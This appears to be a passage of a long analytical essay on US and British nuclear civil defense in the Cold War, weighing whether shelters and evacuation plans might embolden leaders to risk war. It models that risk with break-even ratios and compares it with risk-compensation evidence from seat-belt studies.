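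In *Bush Has a Lot More Than His Manhood to Prove*, a hostile opinion piece, Beatty later used the exchange to argue that Bush might be the most dangerous man in America. The exchange supports the narrower conclusion that Bush thought one side could come out ahead and counted protected civilians as part of that. He held no office at the time, he was arguing about how many weapons the country needed, and he did not say that he would take a greater risk of war for any purpose.

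The second interview was with Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense who dealt with nuclear forces. Jones had managed tests at Boeing in which workers buried machines and set off explosives near them, and he had concluded that industry could survive by burying its machines. He recommended that people shelter in holes roofed with doors and a thick layer of earth. TIME's *Dig a Hole* quotes him as saying, "Everyone's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around."

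Jones was right that the three feet of earth he had in mind would protect a family well from fallout, but wrong that everyone would survive. The hole would not save a family close to the explosion, and FEMA itself estimated that about 45 million Americans would die even if the evacuation worked.

A Senate subcommittee summoned Jones to explain the remark, but the Pentagon sent Assistant Secretary Richard Perle in his place. Jones finally testified on March 31, 1982, and said people had misinterpreted it. Scheer said he had the interview on tape. Jones had also estimated that the country could recover in two to four years "if we used the Russian methods," according to a New York Times obituary quoted by Kelly in *Thomas K. Jones, Arms Negotiator Who Made the Derided ‘Enough Shovels’ Remark*. The condition suggests that he was recommending a program he thought the Soviet Union already had,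 rather than describing what would happen to Americans in 1982.

His remark shows that at least one senior official greatly overrated civil defense, but not that the president or the secretary of defense agreed with him. Documents and public statements from people higher up are better evidence, and they are mixed. The Center for Defense Information reported that Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger had approved guidance under which American nuclear forces "must prevail even under the condition of a prolonged war." FEMA's director, Louis Giuffrida, said in October 1981 that the administration was trying to inject a "long-war mentality." Reagan's directive called for the population to survive even a protracted nuclear war. It also called for protection against Soviet coercion, an idea that his supporters developed at length.

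On the other side, Perle told the senators that preparing for an attack did not mean neglecting to prevent one. Reagan said in a radio address on April 17, 1982, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." A government can hold this view and still order its forces to prevail if war comes, since military planners need an objective. Critics worried that people who spend years planning to prevail might come to find such a war less frightening. The Weinberger guidance is consistent with that worry, but it is not evidence that anyone took a risk because of it.

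### The physicians' refusal

Physicians for Social Responsibility, which Boston doctors had founded in 1961, became the best-known opponent of the program. "There is no effective civil defense," it stated in a publication Zuckerman quotes. The group argued that blast, heat and radiation would kill people even in shelters, and that fallout would reach evacuees. FEMA answered that nuclear war would be an "unparalleled disaster" but need not be an "unmitigated" one, and that civil defense could save tens of millions of people.

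The doctors' claim goes too far if applied to every shelter in every attack, because earth does stop radiation. Their case is stronger for the weeks after the attack. *The Counterfeit Ark* (1983), edited by the physician Jennifer Leaning and the urban planner Langley Keyes, collects critical essays on the plan, including H. Jack Geiger's on medicine and public health under relocation and Irwin Redlener's on children.

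Greenfield illustrates the medical difficulty. The town had doctors, hospital beds and sewers for roughly 20,000 people and would suddenly have had to serve 120,000. Some of the newcomers would depend on insulin or dialysis, and infection would spread in crowded shelters. If bombs then destroyed Boston, they would destroy most of the region's large hospitals too. The country had only one or two thousand beds for severe burns, and a single explosion over a city could burn more than 10,000 people.

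Many physicians also refused to help with planning. In 1980 the Pentagon began asking civilian hospitals to promise beds for casualties from a large war overseas. Officials described this as preparation for a conventional war, but the staffs of some hospitals expected such a war to turn nuclear and declined. They thought their cooperation would reassure the public that medicine could cope, when they believed only prevention could help.

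If medical planning could have saved even a few hundred thousand people after a limited attack, those lives have to be weighed against any benefit of the refusal. The doctors' position therefore depended heavily on their claim that civil defense was useless, and on their having some real influence over the chance of war.

### How a useless plan could embolden anyone

The Center for Defense Information held that nobody could protect the population effectively, and also that "the active pursuit of and belief in" a large civil defense program would make war more likely. These two claims seem to conflict. If an evacuation would save nobody, planning one gives a president no more reason to run a risk.

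A useless evacuation plan can embolden a president, but only one who believes it would work. *A Blast From the Past*, Morrissey's 1983 article in The Progressive, includes the argument that the real danger is that American or Soviet leaders might believe civil defense gives them security or bargaining strength. Critics therefore had to show both that the plan was bad and that someone with power over war thought it was good. They had plenty of evidence that the plan was bad, but little besides Jones and a few official phrases to show that anyone with that power believed in it.

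If the physicians had convinced Reagan that relocation would fail, they would have removed the false confidence that other critics feared, and so weakened those critics' argument.

The sociologist Lee Clarke later offered an explanation of how planners can come to believe in a plan like this. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he studied plans for large oil spills, nuclear power accidents and nuclear war. He called many of them "fantasy documents," meaning plans for disasters that an organization has almost no experience of and little ability to control. Such a plan is a poor guide to action, but it can persuade people that the organization has the problem under control. Clarke did not think the planners had to be lying, and the plan may reassure them too.

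Nobody had ever moved 145 million Americans out of the path of a nuclear attack, so planners relied on what they knew about familiar events such as rush hours and hurricanes. Forbes was confident about Route 2 because his plan called for only half the normal rush-hour flow of cars. FEMA's planners expected overwhelmingly law-abiding behavior because people had mostly behaved well in earlier evacuations. This was reasonable evidence about traffic and floods, but nobody knew how far it applied to people who expected a hydrogen bomb within days.

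Planners can also gain confidence by dividing the problem into parts. FEMA estimated that its newspaper articles and films alone might save another 8 to 12 percent of the population, or 18 to 27 million people. Once each part has its own specialist and its own number, the whole looks well understood. But suppose that relocation needed six things to go right, such as timely warning, an orderly journey and enough food, and that each had an independent 80 percent chance. A planner who worked on any one of them could honestly report that it would probably succeed, but all six would go right only about a quarter of the time.

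For such a plan to affect a decision about war, the president has to adopt the planners' confidence without the conditions they attached to it. This can happen easily. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* (1985), written in support of the program, described it as intended to double the number of Americans who would survive, without mentioning warning time or Soviet targeting.

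Some evidence suggests, however, that leaders had little faith in relocation. FEMA's request for 1983 included just $1.1 million for stocking shelters, a task it expected to cost more than $1 billion. The larger sums may have been planned for later years, but leaders who were relying on relocation in a crisis would have had good reason to stock the shelters first.

An evacuation could also cause a war without making anyone bolder. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that relocation could make nuclear war seem closer and destabilize a crisis, and that an attack during the evacuation might kill more people than if everyone had stayed put. Waskow had feared the same thing in 1961. FEMA answered that the United States would evacuate only after the Soviet Union did, but nothing in the plan prevented a president from ordering an evacuation first.

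Residents of Burlington, Connecticut, made fun of this problem by staging a mock evacuation to Becket, Massachusetts, their assigned host town. They called themselves the Burlington Organization for the Movement of Bodies to Safety, or BOMBS. Before leaving, they cabled the Soviet government that their departure was not the prelude to a nuclear attack.

### *Protect and Survive* in Britain

Britain had a similar dispute over advice to stay at home rather than evacuate. In 1980 the government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told families to build a refuge at home from doors and bags of earth and prepare to stay indoors for two weeks. The military historian Michael Howard argued in a letter to The Times that Britain needed civil defense to make its nuclear deterrent credible, particularly with American cruise missiles on the way. E. P. Thompson, a historian and peace campaigner,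 replied the same year with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*. He thought that the booklet and the missiles were part of the same preparation for war, and that calm household instructions helped people to accept nuclear war as thinkable when they ought to resist it. The public's response does not fit this fear very well. The booklet seems to have alarmed at least as many people as it soothed, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew rapidly in the following years, though mainly because of the missiles. In 1982 the government called off a national civil defense exercise, Hard Rock, after many local councils refused to take part.

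### Local refusals and the end of the plan

American cities had begun to reject evacuation plans a year earlier. In the spring of 1981, FEMA's planners presented the Greenfield route to the Cambridge City Council, and all nine councilors voted against it, making Cambridge the first local government to refuse. The council concluded that disarmament was "the sole means of protecting Cambridge citizens from nuclear warfare," and that summer it mailed a ten-page booklet about nuclear weapons to 30,000 homes. Forbes called the vote a political move and said the councilors would not really sit near ground zero and watch.

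Other places followed, including San Francisco, Sacramento, New York, Houston and Greensboro, North Carolina, according to Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982). Clanahan told Garcia that only 11 of 3,000 cities had opposed the planning. GAO reported 39 communities by June 1982, so either the movement spread quickly or FEMA was using a narrower definition. Thirty-nine was only about 1 percent of the places that needed plans, but several were among the country's largest cities, where relocation was supposed to save the most lives.

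A refusal did not always stop the work, and in two of the regions GAO visited, state planners carried on despite local opposition. Neglect may have done more harm than refusal. Most local governments helped the planners collect information but did little to update or rehearse the finished plan. Virginia had assigned some of its counties to receive people from Maryland and Washington, D.C., but the three had barely coordinated. Some state planners feared that the Defense Department would need the same highways for its troops.

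Congress never voted the plan down, and in May 1984 the House rejected, by 301 votes to 87, a proposal to end spending on civil defense against nuclear attack. The administration itself made the decisive cut early in 1985, when the Office of Management and Budget proposed $119 million for civil defense, down from $181 million and far below the $285 million that FEMA had wanted. On March 6 the Heritage Foundation wrote that this "apparently spells the effective end" of crisis relocation.

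Cost is the most likely reason the government gave up the evacuation plan. The budget office and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had both expressed reservations in 1982 because the full program might cost more than $10 billion. The refusals probably made the decision easier, since the plan depended on the cooperation of New York and Houston. In 1987 Reagan formally replaced his 1982 directive with a new one, which the Journal of Civil Defense (1987) printed that June.

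## The defense of shelters as insurance and as bargaining strength

Reagan's 1982 directive gave two reasons for protecting civilians, and many other supporters of civil defense used both. One was insurance. War might come by accident or miscalculation, and a government that had failed to prevent it would still owe its people protection. The other was bargaining strength, because the Soviet Union would find it harder to bully a country that could limit its losses.

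These two defenses of shelters contradict each other on the critics' charge. If shelters are only insurance, they don't change a president's willingness to risk war. But they can add bargaining strength only by making him more willing, or at least by making Soviet leaders think he is.

### Insurance against a war nobody chose

Two months before his Berlin broadcast, Kennedy (1961), in *Urgent National Needs*, told Congress that civil defense would be expensive, could not guarantee protection against blast, and could not deter a nuclear attack. Only weapons that could survive an attack and destroy the attacker would deter one. Kennedy said that a country with such weapons did not need civil defense for deterrence, and that civil defense would be no substitute if the weapons were lacking.

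Kennedy wanted shelters because deterrence assumes "rational calculations by rational men." An irrational attack, an accident or an enemy miscalculation could start a war that no threat would have prevented. He still called shelters insurance in his July 1961 broadcast, quoted in *Crisis Relocation and Nuclear Deterrence* (Kiser, 1986), but in the same speech he promised to meet force with force over Berlin. Soviet leaders had little reason to treat the two parts of the speech as unrelated.

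President Carter's officials reviewed civil defense policy in 1978. Samuel Huntington, a political scientist then on the National Security Council staff, sent a summary of their review to the president's national security adviser in *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*. According to the officials, the insurance argument assumes that civil defense has "neither a positive nor negative effect on deterrence" and little effect on how leaders handle a crisis.

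The usual reason for believing this is that even a well-protected country would lose so many people that no sane leader would choose war. Harold Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, told a House committee in 1966, in testimony that Kiser quotes, that even with anti-missile weapons, shelters and other defenses, American casualties would be so high that nuclear war would be "an unacceptable course of action for us." He doubted that cutting casualties from 120 million to 60 million was worth much.

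Brown was arguing against large spending on defenses, but a supporter of shelters can accept his view of war and still think shelters are valuable. If 60 million and 120 million casualties both far exceed anything at stake in Berlin, reducing casualties from 120 million to 60 million gives no president a reason to start a war, but it would still matter enormously to the 60 million people spared. When Carter's arms control agency raised the old objection that survivors of a nuclear war would envy the dead, Huntington replied that this was "something for the survivors, not us, to decide."

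But presidents in a crisis usually choose how much risk of war to accept, rather than choosing between war and peace. Even a sane and conscientious president might accept slightly more risk if the likely toll were lower. The insurance argument therefore also depends on the claim that he would ignore the difference or hardly notice it.

That claim is easier to believe for some of the wars on Kennedy's list than for others. A faulty radar or a deranged Soviet commander would be about as likely to start a war whether or not Americans had shelters. But the text of Kennedy's speech also lists a war of escalation, in which each side keeps raising the stakes. The president's own choices would help cause such a war, and shelters might make him a little less cautious, just as fire insurance might make a homeowner a little more careless with cigarettes.

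### The physicists' debate of 1976

*Civil defense in limited war* (Broyles, Wigner and Drell 1976), a debate in the magazine Physics Today, covered both arguments for shelters. Arthur Broyles, of the University of Florida, and Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, supported a large civil defense program. Sidney Drell, deputy director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, opposed it.

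The physicists were responding to a change in American nuclear policy. In January 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger announced plans for more accurate missiles, which could attack military targets with smaller explosions. The Pentagon began to discuss limited nuclear war, with civil defense to keep deaths down. The table gives the physicists' main estimates. The percentages are theirs, and the numbers of people in the first three rows are based on a population of about 215 million.

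| Soviet attack | American protection | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of destructive force aimed at civilian targets | Existing arrangements | 45 percent, or 97 million |
| The same | Evacuation | 11 percent, or 24 million |
| The same | Blast shelters | 5.5 percent, or 12 million |
| One 1-megaton air explosion over each missile silo | Existing shelters, basements and houses | 0.8 million |
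| Two 550-kiloton explosions at each silo | The same, with weaker shielding | 5.6 million |
| Two 3-megaton explosions at each silo | The same, with weaker shielding | 18.3 million |

Broyles and Wigner took the first three estimates from a study that the National Security Council organized. Preparing to evacuate would cost about $500 million, and building blast shelters would cost $35 billion. Evacuees who dug their own shelters in the countryside might do as well as people in blast shelters. This would cost little more than evacuation alone, but people would need two or three days to leave the cities and dig.

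The 11 percent figure for evacuation looks optimistic compared with the estimates in the review that Huntington summarized two years later. Carter's officials estimated that 10 to 40 percent of Americans would die in a major war in the mid-1980s even after a successful evacuation, and 30 to 50 percent if the Soviet Union targeted the evacuees. They counted only immediate deaths and assumed about a week's warning.

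Drell was writing about a smaller war, a Soviet attack on American missile silos. Schlesinger had told a Senate subcommittee in September 1974 that an attack on all 1,054 silos might kill fewer than 800,000 people. The Pentagon's estimate assumed that about 35 percent of Americans would spend 30 days in well-shielded shelters and another 20 percent in basements. It also assumed a weak attack. Drell calculated that this attack would destroy well under half of the silos, even if every Soviet missile worked perfectly, and would invite a devastating reply. An attack that destroyed 80 percent of the silos would kill 18.3 million people and still leave the United States with about 210 of those missiles, along with its bombers and missile submarines.

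Schlesinger used the low estimate to argue that nobody could dismiss limited nuclear attacks on the grounds that they would kill huge numbers of civilians. Drell thought the Pentagon was making limited nuclear war look "palatable." Schlesinger's argument is better evidence for the critics than the remark about shovels, because a secretary of defense was supporting a change in nuclear doctrine with casualty figures that partly depended on shelters. But he was discussing which attacks were plausible, including Soviet ones, and did not say that a president should accept a greater risk of war.

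Drell supported the existing program of marking and stocking shelters as insurance against an accidental launch, a reactor accident or a hurricane. He objected to mass evacuation and to the training it would require. Under a 1962 government guide, a shelter for 100 people needed a staff of 25, 10 to 12 of whom had to train in advance. Drell doubted that the public would cooperate on this scale unless the government frightened people about nuclear war, as he thought it had in 1961 and 1962. He also feared that Soviet leaders might take evacuation rehearsals as preparation for a first strike.

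Broyles and Wigner agreed with Drell about the rehearsals and asked why Soviet ones didn't alarm him. Drell replied that he knew of no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever rehearsed a mass evacuation, and that some of the many emigrants would surely have mentioned it. He added that Soviet civil defense manuals had copied the ranges of bomb damage from American sources and changed "miles" to "kilometers" without converting the numbers.

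Broyles and Wigner saw civil defense as more than insurance, writing that it might decide the balance of power in a future crisis. They doubted that the United States, exposed as it was, would "accept the casualties required to participate in any stage of nuclear war," and they wanted to protect Americans partly for this reason. Their argument concedes the critics' point about shelters and treats it as an advantage.

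They also complained that the Soviet Union could kill fifteen times as many Americans as the United States could kill Soviet citizens. The officials whose work Huntington summarized found a smaller gap. At the midpoints of their ranges, about 50 percent of Americans and 15 percent of Soviet citizens would die at once, so the American share would be a little over three times as large.

### Kahn on threats short of a direct attack

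Herman Kahn made the best-known version of the bargaining argument in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He distinguished deterring an attack on the United States from what he called Type II deterrence, which meant deterring an extreme provocation elsewhere, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

Kahn wanted shelters and evacuation plans partly to make a threat of nuclear war over Western Europe more convincing. Hagan, who opposed shelters, identified the same use for them a year later.

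Kahn also asked many Americans how many deaths the country should be willing to accept to honor its commitments in Europe. After some discussion, most named a figure between 10 million and 60 million. The upper figure was about a third of the population at the time. These were conversations rather than a survey, and none of the people he asked had to make the decision.

Still, their answers show how the bargaining argument is supposed to work. According to Huntington, about half of the population would die in a major war without better evacuation plans, and about a quarter with them. A president who shared the views of Kahn's acquaintances would find losing half the population unacceptable whatever the Soviet Union did in Europe, but he might keep his promise to fight if the toll were a quarter. This willingness could reassure an ally and worry a Soviet planner, but it is also what the critics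 feared.

### Carter's and Reagan's directives

By 1976 this reasoning had appeared in the Pentagon's annual report. Opening hearings that year, a member of the US Congress quoted Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld's warning that the difference between Soviet and American civil defense affected the credibility of the American deterrent.

Carter's officials treated insurance and bargaining strength as rival policies. Under insurance, the government would base its spending on how likely a war was, how bad it would be and what protection cost, and it could ignore the Soviet program. Under a policy that Huntington and his colleagues called "equivalent survivability," the aim was for roughly the same proportion of people, leaders and industry to survive in both countries, so the right amount of American civil defense would depend on what the Soviet Union did.

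The officials listed the assumptions behind the bargaining argument, including that each side counts the other's population protection when it weighs risks, that an unprotected country will hesitate to act, and that a gap in civil defense would encourage Soviet leaders to take risks and refuse to compromise. Skeptics inside the government answered that the destruction would be too great, and the estimates too uncertain, for civil defense to affect anyone's calculations. The review also recorded the critics' fear that civil defense would give leaders the illusion that they could limit the damage. It left out the possibility that shelters would embolden leaders because they worked.

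Huntington favored equivalent survivability. He expected the State Department and the budget office to prefer insurance and the arms control agency to call civil defense useless. The program he supported would cost $1.6 billion over five years instead of $700 million, and would cut the time needed to get the evacuation plans ready from a year to one or two weeks. He wrote that a year was too long unless the Soviet Union gave that much notice of another crisis like the Berlin blockade or the Cuban missile deployment. The two countries had gone through both of those crises without going to war, and he wanted civil defense ready for the next one.

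He also had a bureaucratic motive. Equivalent survivability would help protect the program from the budget office and stop the new emergency agency from concentrating on natural disasters. Officials may therefore have found the bargaining argument useful for winning money even if they doubted it would impress Soviet leaders.

Carter signed Presidential Directive 41 in September 1978. *The New Case for Civil Defense*, a 1984 Heritage Foundation paper, described it as making civil defense a substantial part of the strategic balance, with a seven-year program of about $2 billion. Kiser, an Army officer, also read the directive as recognizing that civil defense could contribute to deterrence. In 1980 Congress wrote a similar view into the Civil Defense Act. Funding did not follow, and Kiser thought Carter had done little for the program beyond rhetoric.

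In National Security Decision Directive 26, Reagan called civil defense "an essential ingredient of our nuclear deterrent forces," whereas Kennedy had told Congress that it could not deter an attack. The White House listed deterrence first among the program's aims, followed by reducing the chance that the Soviet Union could coerce the United States in a crisis. Survival if deterrence failed, the insurance aim, came third. Louis Giuffrida, FEMA's director, presented the program to a House subcommittee in March 1982, and the Heritage Foundation cited his statement as its source for these aims. Supporters often called the danger of coercion nuclear blackmail, meaning that the Soviet Union might evacuate its own cities, make a demand, and count on the United States to give in because its population was still exposed.

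Reagan also wanted people to see the strategic balance as "favorable to the US," which is more than Huntington had asked for. Two countries can both insure their people and have the same proportion of survivors, but only one can have the advantage. If each pursues it, any success by one gives the other a reason to build more.

### Can a government use both arguments?

The Office of Technology Assessment reported both sides of the dispute. Some observers thought civil defense made American retaliation more credible, while others thought it would lead people to believe they could survive a nuclear war. Both groups could easily have been describing the same effect, as Fromm and National Review had both recognized in the early 1960s.

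In May 1961, Kennedy defended shelters only as insurance, so he didn't have to explain how they could strengthen a president's resolve without making him readier to run risks. Reagan defended them as both insurance and a source of bargaining strength, so he did need to explain this. The Heritage Foundation tried to answer the critics by distinguishing prudent preparation from a desire to fight a nuclear war. But most critics worried that shelters would make even a president who wanted to avoid nuclear war readier to risk one.

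The Heritage Foundation also called American civil defense "fundamentally nonthreatening" and the Soviet program "dangerously destabilizing" unless the United States matched it. If protection makes Soviet leaders bolder, it would presumably affect American leaders too. The foundation suggested that Soviet leaders might accept losses that Americans would not, because their country had lost 20 million people in the Second World War and millions more under Stalin. This might explain why Soviet leaders would be more dangerous in general, but not why shelters would change their behavior and leave an American president's unchanged. Leaders who care less about deaths should, if anything, respond less to a plan that reduces them.

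A government could claim shelters as both insurance and bargaining strength by relying on the bluff Hagan described, in which shelters lead Soviet leaders to think the president is readier to risk war when he is not. It could then say truthfully that shelters had not changed his readiness. But the bluff works only while Soviet leaders are mistaken about him, and it gives him no reason to stand firm if they test him.

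A better reconciliation is to accept that shelters make the president firmer and argue that he will therefore face fewer challenges. Soviet leaders make a demand over Berlin because they expect him to give in. If they know he won't, they have less reason to make it. He would take a greater risk in each confrontation, but there would be fewer of them, so the overall chance of war could fall.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Soviet Union would make ten serious demands over some period, and a president with an unprotected public would refuse half of them. That makes five standoffs, each with some chance of ending in war. With shelters, he would refuse 80 percent of demands. If Soviet leaders then made only six, he would refuse 4.8 on average, and the danger would fall slightly. If they made seven, he would refuse 5.6, and the danger would rise. Shelters reduce the danger only if the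 number of demands shrinks by a larger factor than the share he refuses grows.

Even that may not be enough, because the remaining standoffs could be more dangerous than the ones that shelters prevented. Soviet leaders who expected an easy victory would be the first to stop making demands. Those who still made a demand, knowing that the president would probably refuse, would tend to be the ones who cared most about it or were most confident in their own forces. Nobody knows how large any of these effects would be.

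The reconciliation also depends on Soviet leaders noticing the protection and believing in it. If Marshal Malinovsky meant it when he called shelters coffins, an American shelter program would not have persuaded him to make fewer demands. The program could still have made a president who trusted his officials' estimates firmer in a crisis it had done nothing to prevent, which is the outcome the critics had most reason to fear.

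Some crises also begin without a Soviet decision to test the president. Huntington included the October War of 1973 among the surprises he wanted the country to be ready for, but Egypt and Syria started that war by attacking Israel, and American shelters would have given them little reason to hold back. When a crisis grows out of an ally's quarrel or an accident at a checkpoint, a firmer president may only make it harder for either side to back down.

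A president could also use his new strength to make demands of his own. Supporters usually described the United States as the country resisting coercion, but shelters would protect it just as well if it had started the dispute. Kahn's Type II deterrence covers a threat to defend Western Europe, and the same protection would support a threat to force a Soviet concession somewhere else. If both countries built shelters, each might expect its own to make the other back down.

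The reconciliation suits permanent shelters much better than crisis relocation, the program Carter and Reagan chose. A stocked shelter protects people before anyone makes a demand, so it can discourage the demand, while relocation protects nobody until a crisis has begun. Broyles and Wigner themselves wrote that evacuating during a crisis would "greatly aggravate the situation," and that a country could use evacuation as an aggressive move before a showdown. A well-rehearsed plan might still deter Soviet leaders who believed the president could carry it out in time. In 1978, Huntington estimated that preparation would take a year.

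## How much extra risk-taking would cancel the lives saved

Fromm and National Review both expected shelters to make a president readier to risk war. Neither tried to estimate how much readier he would have to be before the shelters caused more deaths than they prevented. That threshold is easy to calculate, but finding out whether a real leader would cross it is much harder, and most measurements of risk-taking come from drivers and survey respondents.

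### The break-even ratio

The expected number of deaths from a war is the chance of the war multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If the chance is 1 percent a year and a war would kill 100 million unprotected Americans, expected deaths are 1 million a year. In *Crisis Relocation*, a study for the Pentagon's civil defense agency, Nehnevajsa (1975) wrote that fallout protection might save "perhaps 40 or more million lives" in most large attacks aimed mainly at military targets. If such protection saves 40 million, a war kills 60 million and expected deaths fall to 600,000 a year. To bring them back to 1 million, the yearly chance of war would have to rise to 1.67 percent.

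The break-even ratio is the factor by which the probability of catastrophe must rise to cancel the reduction in its damage. It equals the old damage divided by the new damage, here 100 divided by 60, or 1.67. The starting probability does not affect the ratio. The table shows the ratio for estimates that officials and supporters gave at various times, using the midpoints of the ranges from Carter's review.

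| Estimate | Deaths without the plan | Deaths with it | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirana, the existing program in the 1970s | 140 million | about 133 million | 1.05 |
| Carter's officials, evacuation if the Soviet Union targets the evacuees | 50 percent | 40 percent | 1.25 |
| Carter's officials, evacuation otherwise | 50 percent | 25 percent | 2 |
| FEMA, Reagan's program | 60 percent | 20 percent | 3 |
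| Broyles and Wigner, evacuation | 45 percent | 11 percent | 4.1 |
| Holifield, shelters | 50 million | 5 million | 10 |

If Holifield was right, war would have to become ten times as likely to cancel out the lives shelters would save. On Tirana's figures, a rise in the chance of war from 1 percent to 1.05 percent would be enough, and nobody could detect a change that small. Critics who thought civil defense nearly useless therefore needed only a very slight effect on leaders for their argument to hold.

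The ratio also depends on whose deaths one counts. If the same war would kill 150 million people in other countries, American shelters would reduce the total only from 250 million to 210 million, and the ratio would fall from 1.67 to 1.19. Shelters don't keep cities from burning or farmland from being poisoned, so any increase in the chance of war raises the expected damage to both.

If some of the risk comes from accidents, leaders' risk-taking would have to increase more to cancel the same number of lives saved. Suppose half of the 1 percent comes from faulty radars and deranged commanders, which shelters would not affect. The half that depends on leaders' choices would then have to rise from 0.5 percent to 1.17 percent, a factor of 2.33.

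For small changes, a plan backfires only if a 1 percent fall in damage raises the probability by more than 1 percent. Large changes compound, so it takes a 67 percent rise in probability to cancel a 40 percent fall in damage. If *e* is the percentage rise in probability for each 1 percent fall in damage, the probability is multiplied by the break-even ratio raised to the power *e*. The next table applies this to the first example.

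| Compensation | *e* | Yearly chance of war | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 percent | 600,000 |
| Partial | 0.5 | 1.29 percent | 775,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.67 percent | 1 million |
| More than complete | 1.5 | 2.15 percent | 1.29 million |

Critics could be right that shelters make leaders bolder and still be wrong to oppose them, if the compensation is only partial.

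### A leader who weighs the prize against the risk

Suppose a president who stands firm in a crisis can win a prize, such as keeping West Berlin free. Call the value of the prize *B*, the chance of war *q*, and the loss he assigns to war *L*. He stands firm when *B* is greater than *q* times *L*, so the highest chance of war he will accept is *B* divided by *L*.

The prize and the death toll are both measured in millions of lives, so a prize of 2 is one for which a leader would accept 2 million certain deaths. For that prize, he would accept up to a 2 percent risk of a war he expects to kill 100 million people, or up to 3.3 percent if shelters cut the toll to 60 million. His limit rises by a factor of 100/60, or about 1.67, which is the break-even ratio.

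He is still no worse off by his own reckoning. The table follows him through three crises, subtracting the expected loss from the prize.

| Chance of war if he stands firm | Without shelters | With shelters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Stands firm: 2 − 1 = 1 | Stands firm: 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 |
| 3 percent | Gives in: 0 | Stands firm: 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 |
| 4 percent | Gives in: 0 | Gives in: 0 |

No row gets worse, and none would with other numbers, because someone who bears every loss and judges it correctly gains from protection even if he uses it to take more risk. He loses less in any crisis he would have entered anyway, and he enters a new one only when the prize is worth more than the expected loss.

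Expected deaths over the three crises nevertheless rise from 1 million to 2.4 million. A critic who counts only deaths could use this table to show that the shelters backfired. The president could use it to show that they were worth having, because he also counts what taking the risk might gain. He has a case if that gain is the freedom of two million West Berliners, but if it is mostly his own reputation, the people in the shelters have little reason to value it as he does.

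How much the danger grows also depends on which crises occur. If nearly all of them carry a risk below 2 percent, the leader would have stood firm in them without shelters, so the shelters save lives without emboldening him. But if crises are spread evenly between no risk and a 10 percent risk, he stands firm in 1.67 times as many, and their average risk is also 1.67 times as high. War becomes 2.78 times as likely and expected deaths rise by two-thirds, so a perfectly consistent leader can produce more than complete compensation.

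### When protection does harm

A leader who is wrong about the protection can end up worse off by his own standards. Suppose the president believes that shelters will hold deaths to 60 million, but the real figure is 95 million. He will stand firm at any risk up to 3.3 percent, although he would stop at 2.1 percent if he knew the real figure.

In a crisis with a 3 percent chance of war, the leader thinks the expected loss is 1.8 million lives, which is less than the prize of 2 million. The expected loss is actually 2.85 million, so entering the crisis produces a net expected loss of 0.85 million. In a crisis he would have entered anyway, with a 1 percent chance of war, the shelters save an expected 50,000 lives. It would take 17 such crises to make up for entering the 3 percent crisis.

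The opposite error, underestimating the shelters, does the public no harm, so it gave critics the least reason to worry. If shelters would hold deaths to 60 million but the president still expects 100 million, he takes no extra risks, and any war kills 40 million fewer people.

Protection can also do harm when other people bear some of the loss. Suppose a war would kill 100 million foreigners whom the president leaves out of his calculation. Without shelters, he would give in at a 3 percent risk of war. With shelters, he stands firm because he counts only the expected 1.8 million American deaths, which is less than the prize is worth to him. Including the foreigners raises the expected deaths to 4.8 million, more than twice the value of the prize.

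A rival's reaction can undo the benefit even if the president is unselfish and correct. Suppose that without shelters he would stand firm in a crisis with a 1.5 percent chance of war, for an expected 1.5 million deaths. If the sight of Americans entering shelters makes Soviet leaders fear a first strike, and this raises the chance of war to 2.5 percent, expected deaths are again 1.5 million, even with the shelters. Any larger increase makes the shelters a net loss. The rival could also build bigger weapons, which would push the death toll back up while the president still relied on the old estimate. Or it might make fewer demands, as supporters of shelters hoped, and the shelters would then save lives both by making war less likely and by reducing deaths if war came.

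### What drivers do with safer cars

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known claim that extra risk-taking had cancelled all the lives saved by safety measures. The federal government had recently required carmakers to install seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman compared trends in road deaths with economic and other factors and concluded that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate," as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

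Peltzman argued that protected drivers took more risks, causing enough extra deaths among people outside the cars to cancel the lives saved inside them. That would combine risk compensation with moral hazard, since pedestrians would bear some of the risk added by drivers who were themselves protected. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed the finding, citing several studies in which belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among occupants.

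Later economists mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's own model on better data and found little or no effect. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the effect left only a modest net gain, though they could not estimate it precisely. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some compensation but had relied on aggregate data, which makes it hard to separate the effects of a safety rule from those of other changes at the same time.

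Seat-belt laws allow a better test because American states adopted them in different years. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used figures for every state from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt can affect only by changing how he drives. If belts made drivers careless, more of these people should have died as belt use rose. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant increase.

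Cohen and Einav also explained why some earlier researchers had found more deaths where more people wore seat belts. People are more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, so the danger can cause the belt use. When Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use that the laws had caused, the apparent harm disappeared. Comparing civil defense with the danger of war raises the same problem. Kennedy asked for his record shelter budget during the Berlin crisis, so the two rose together whether or not shelters embolden anyone.

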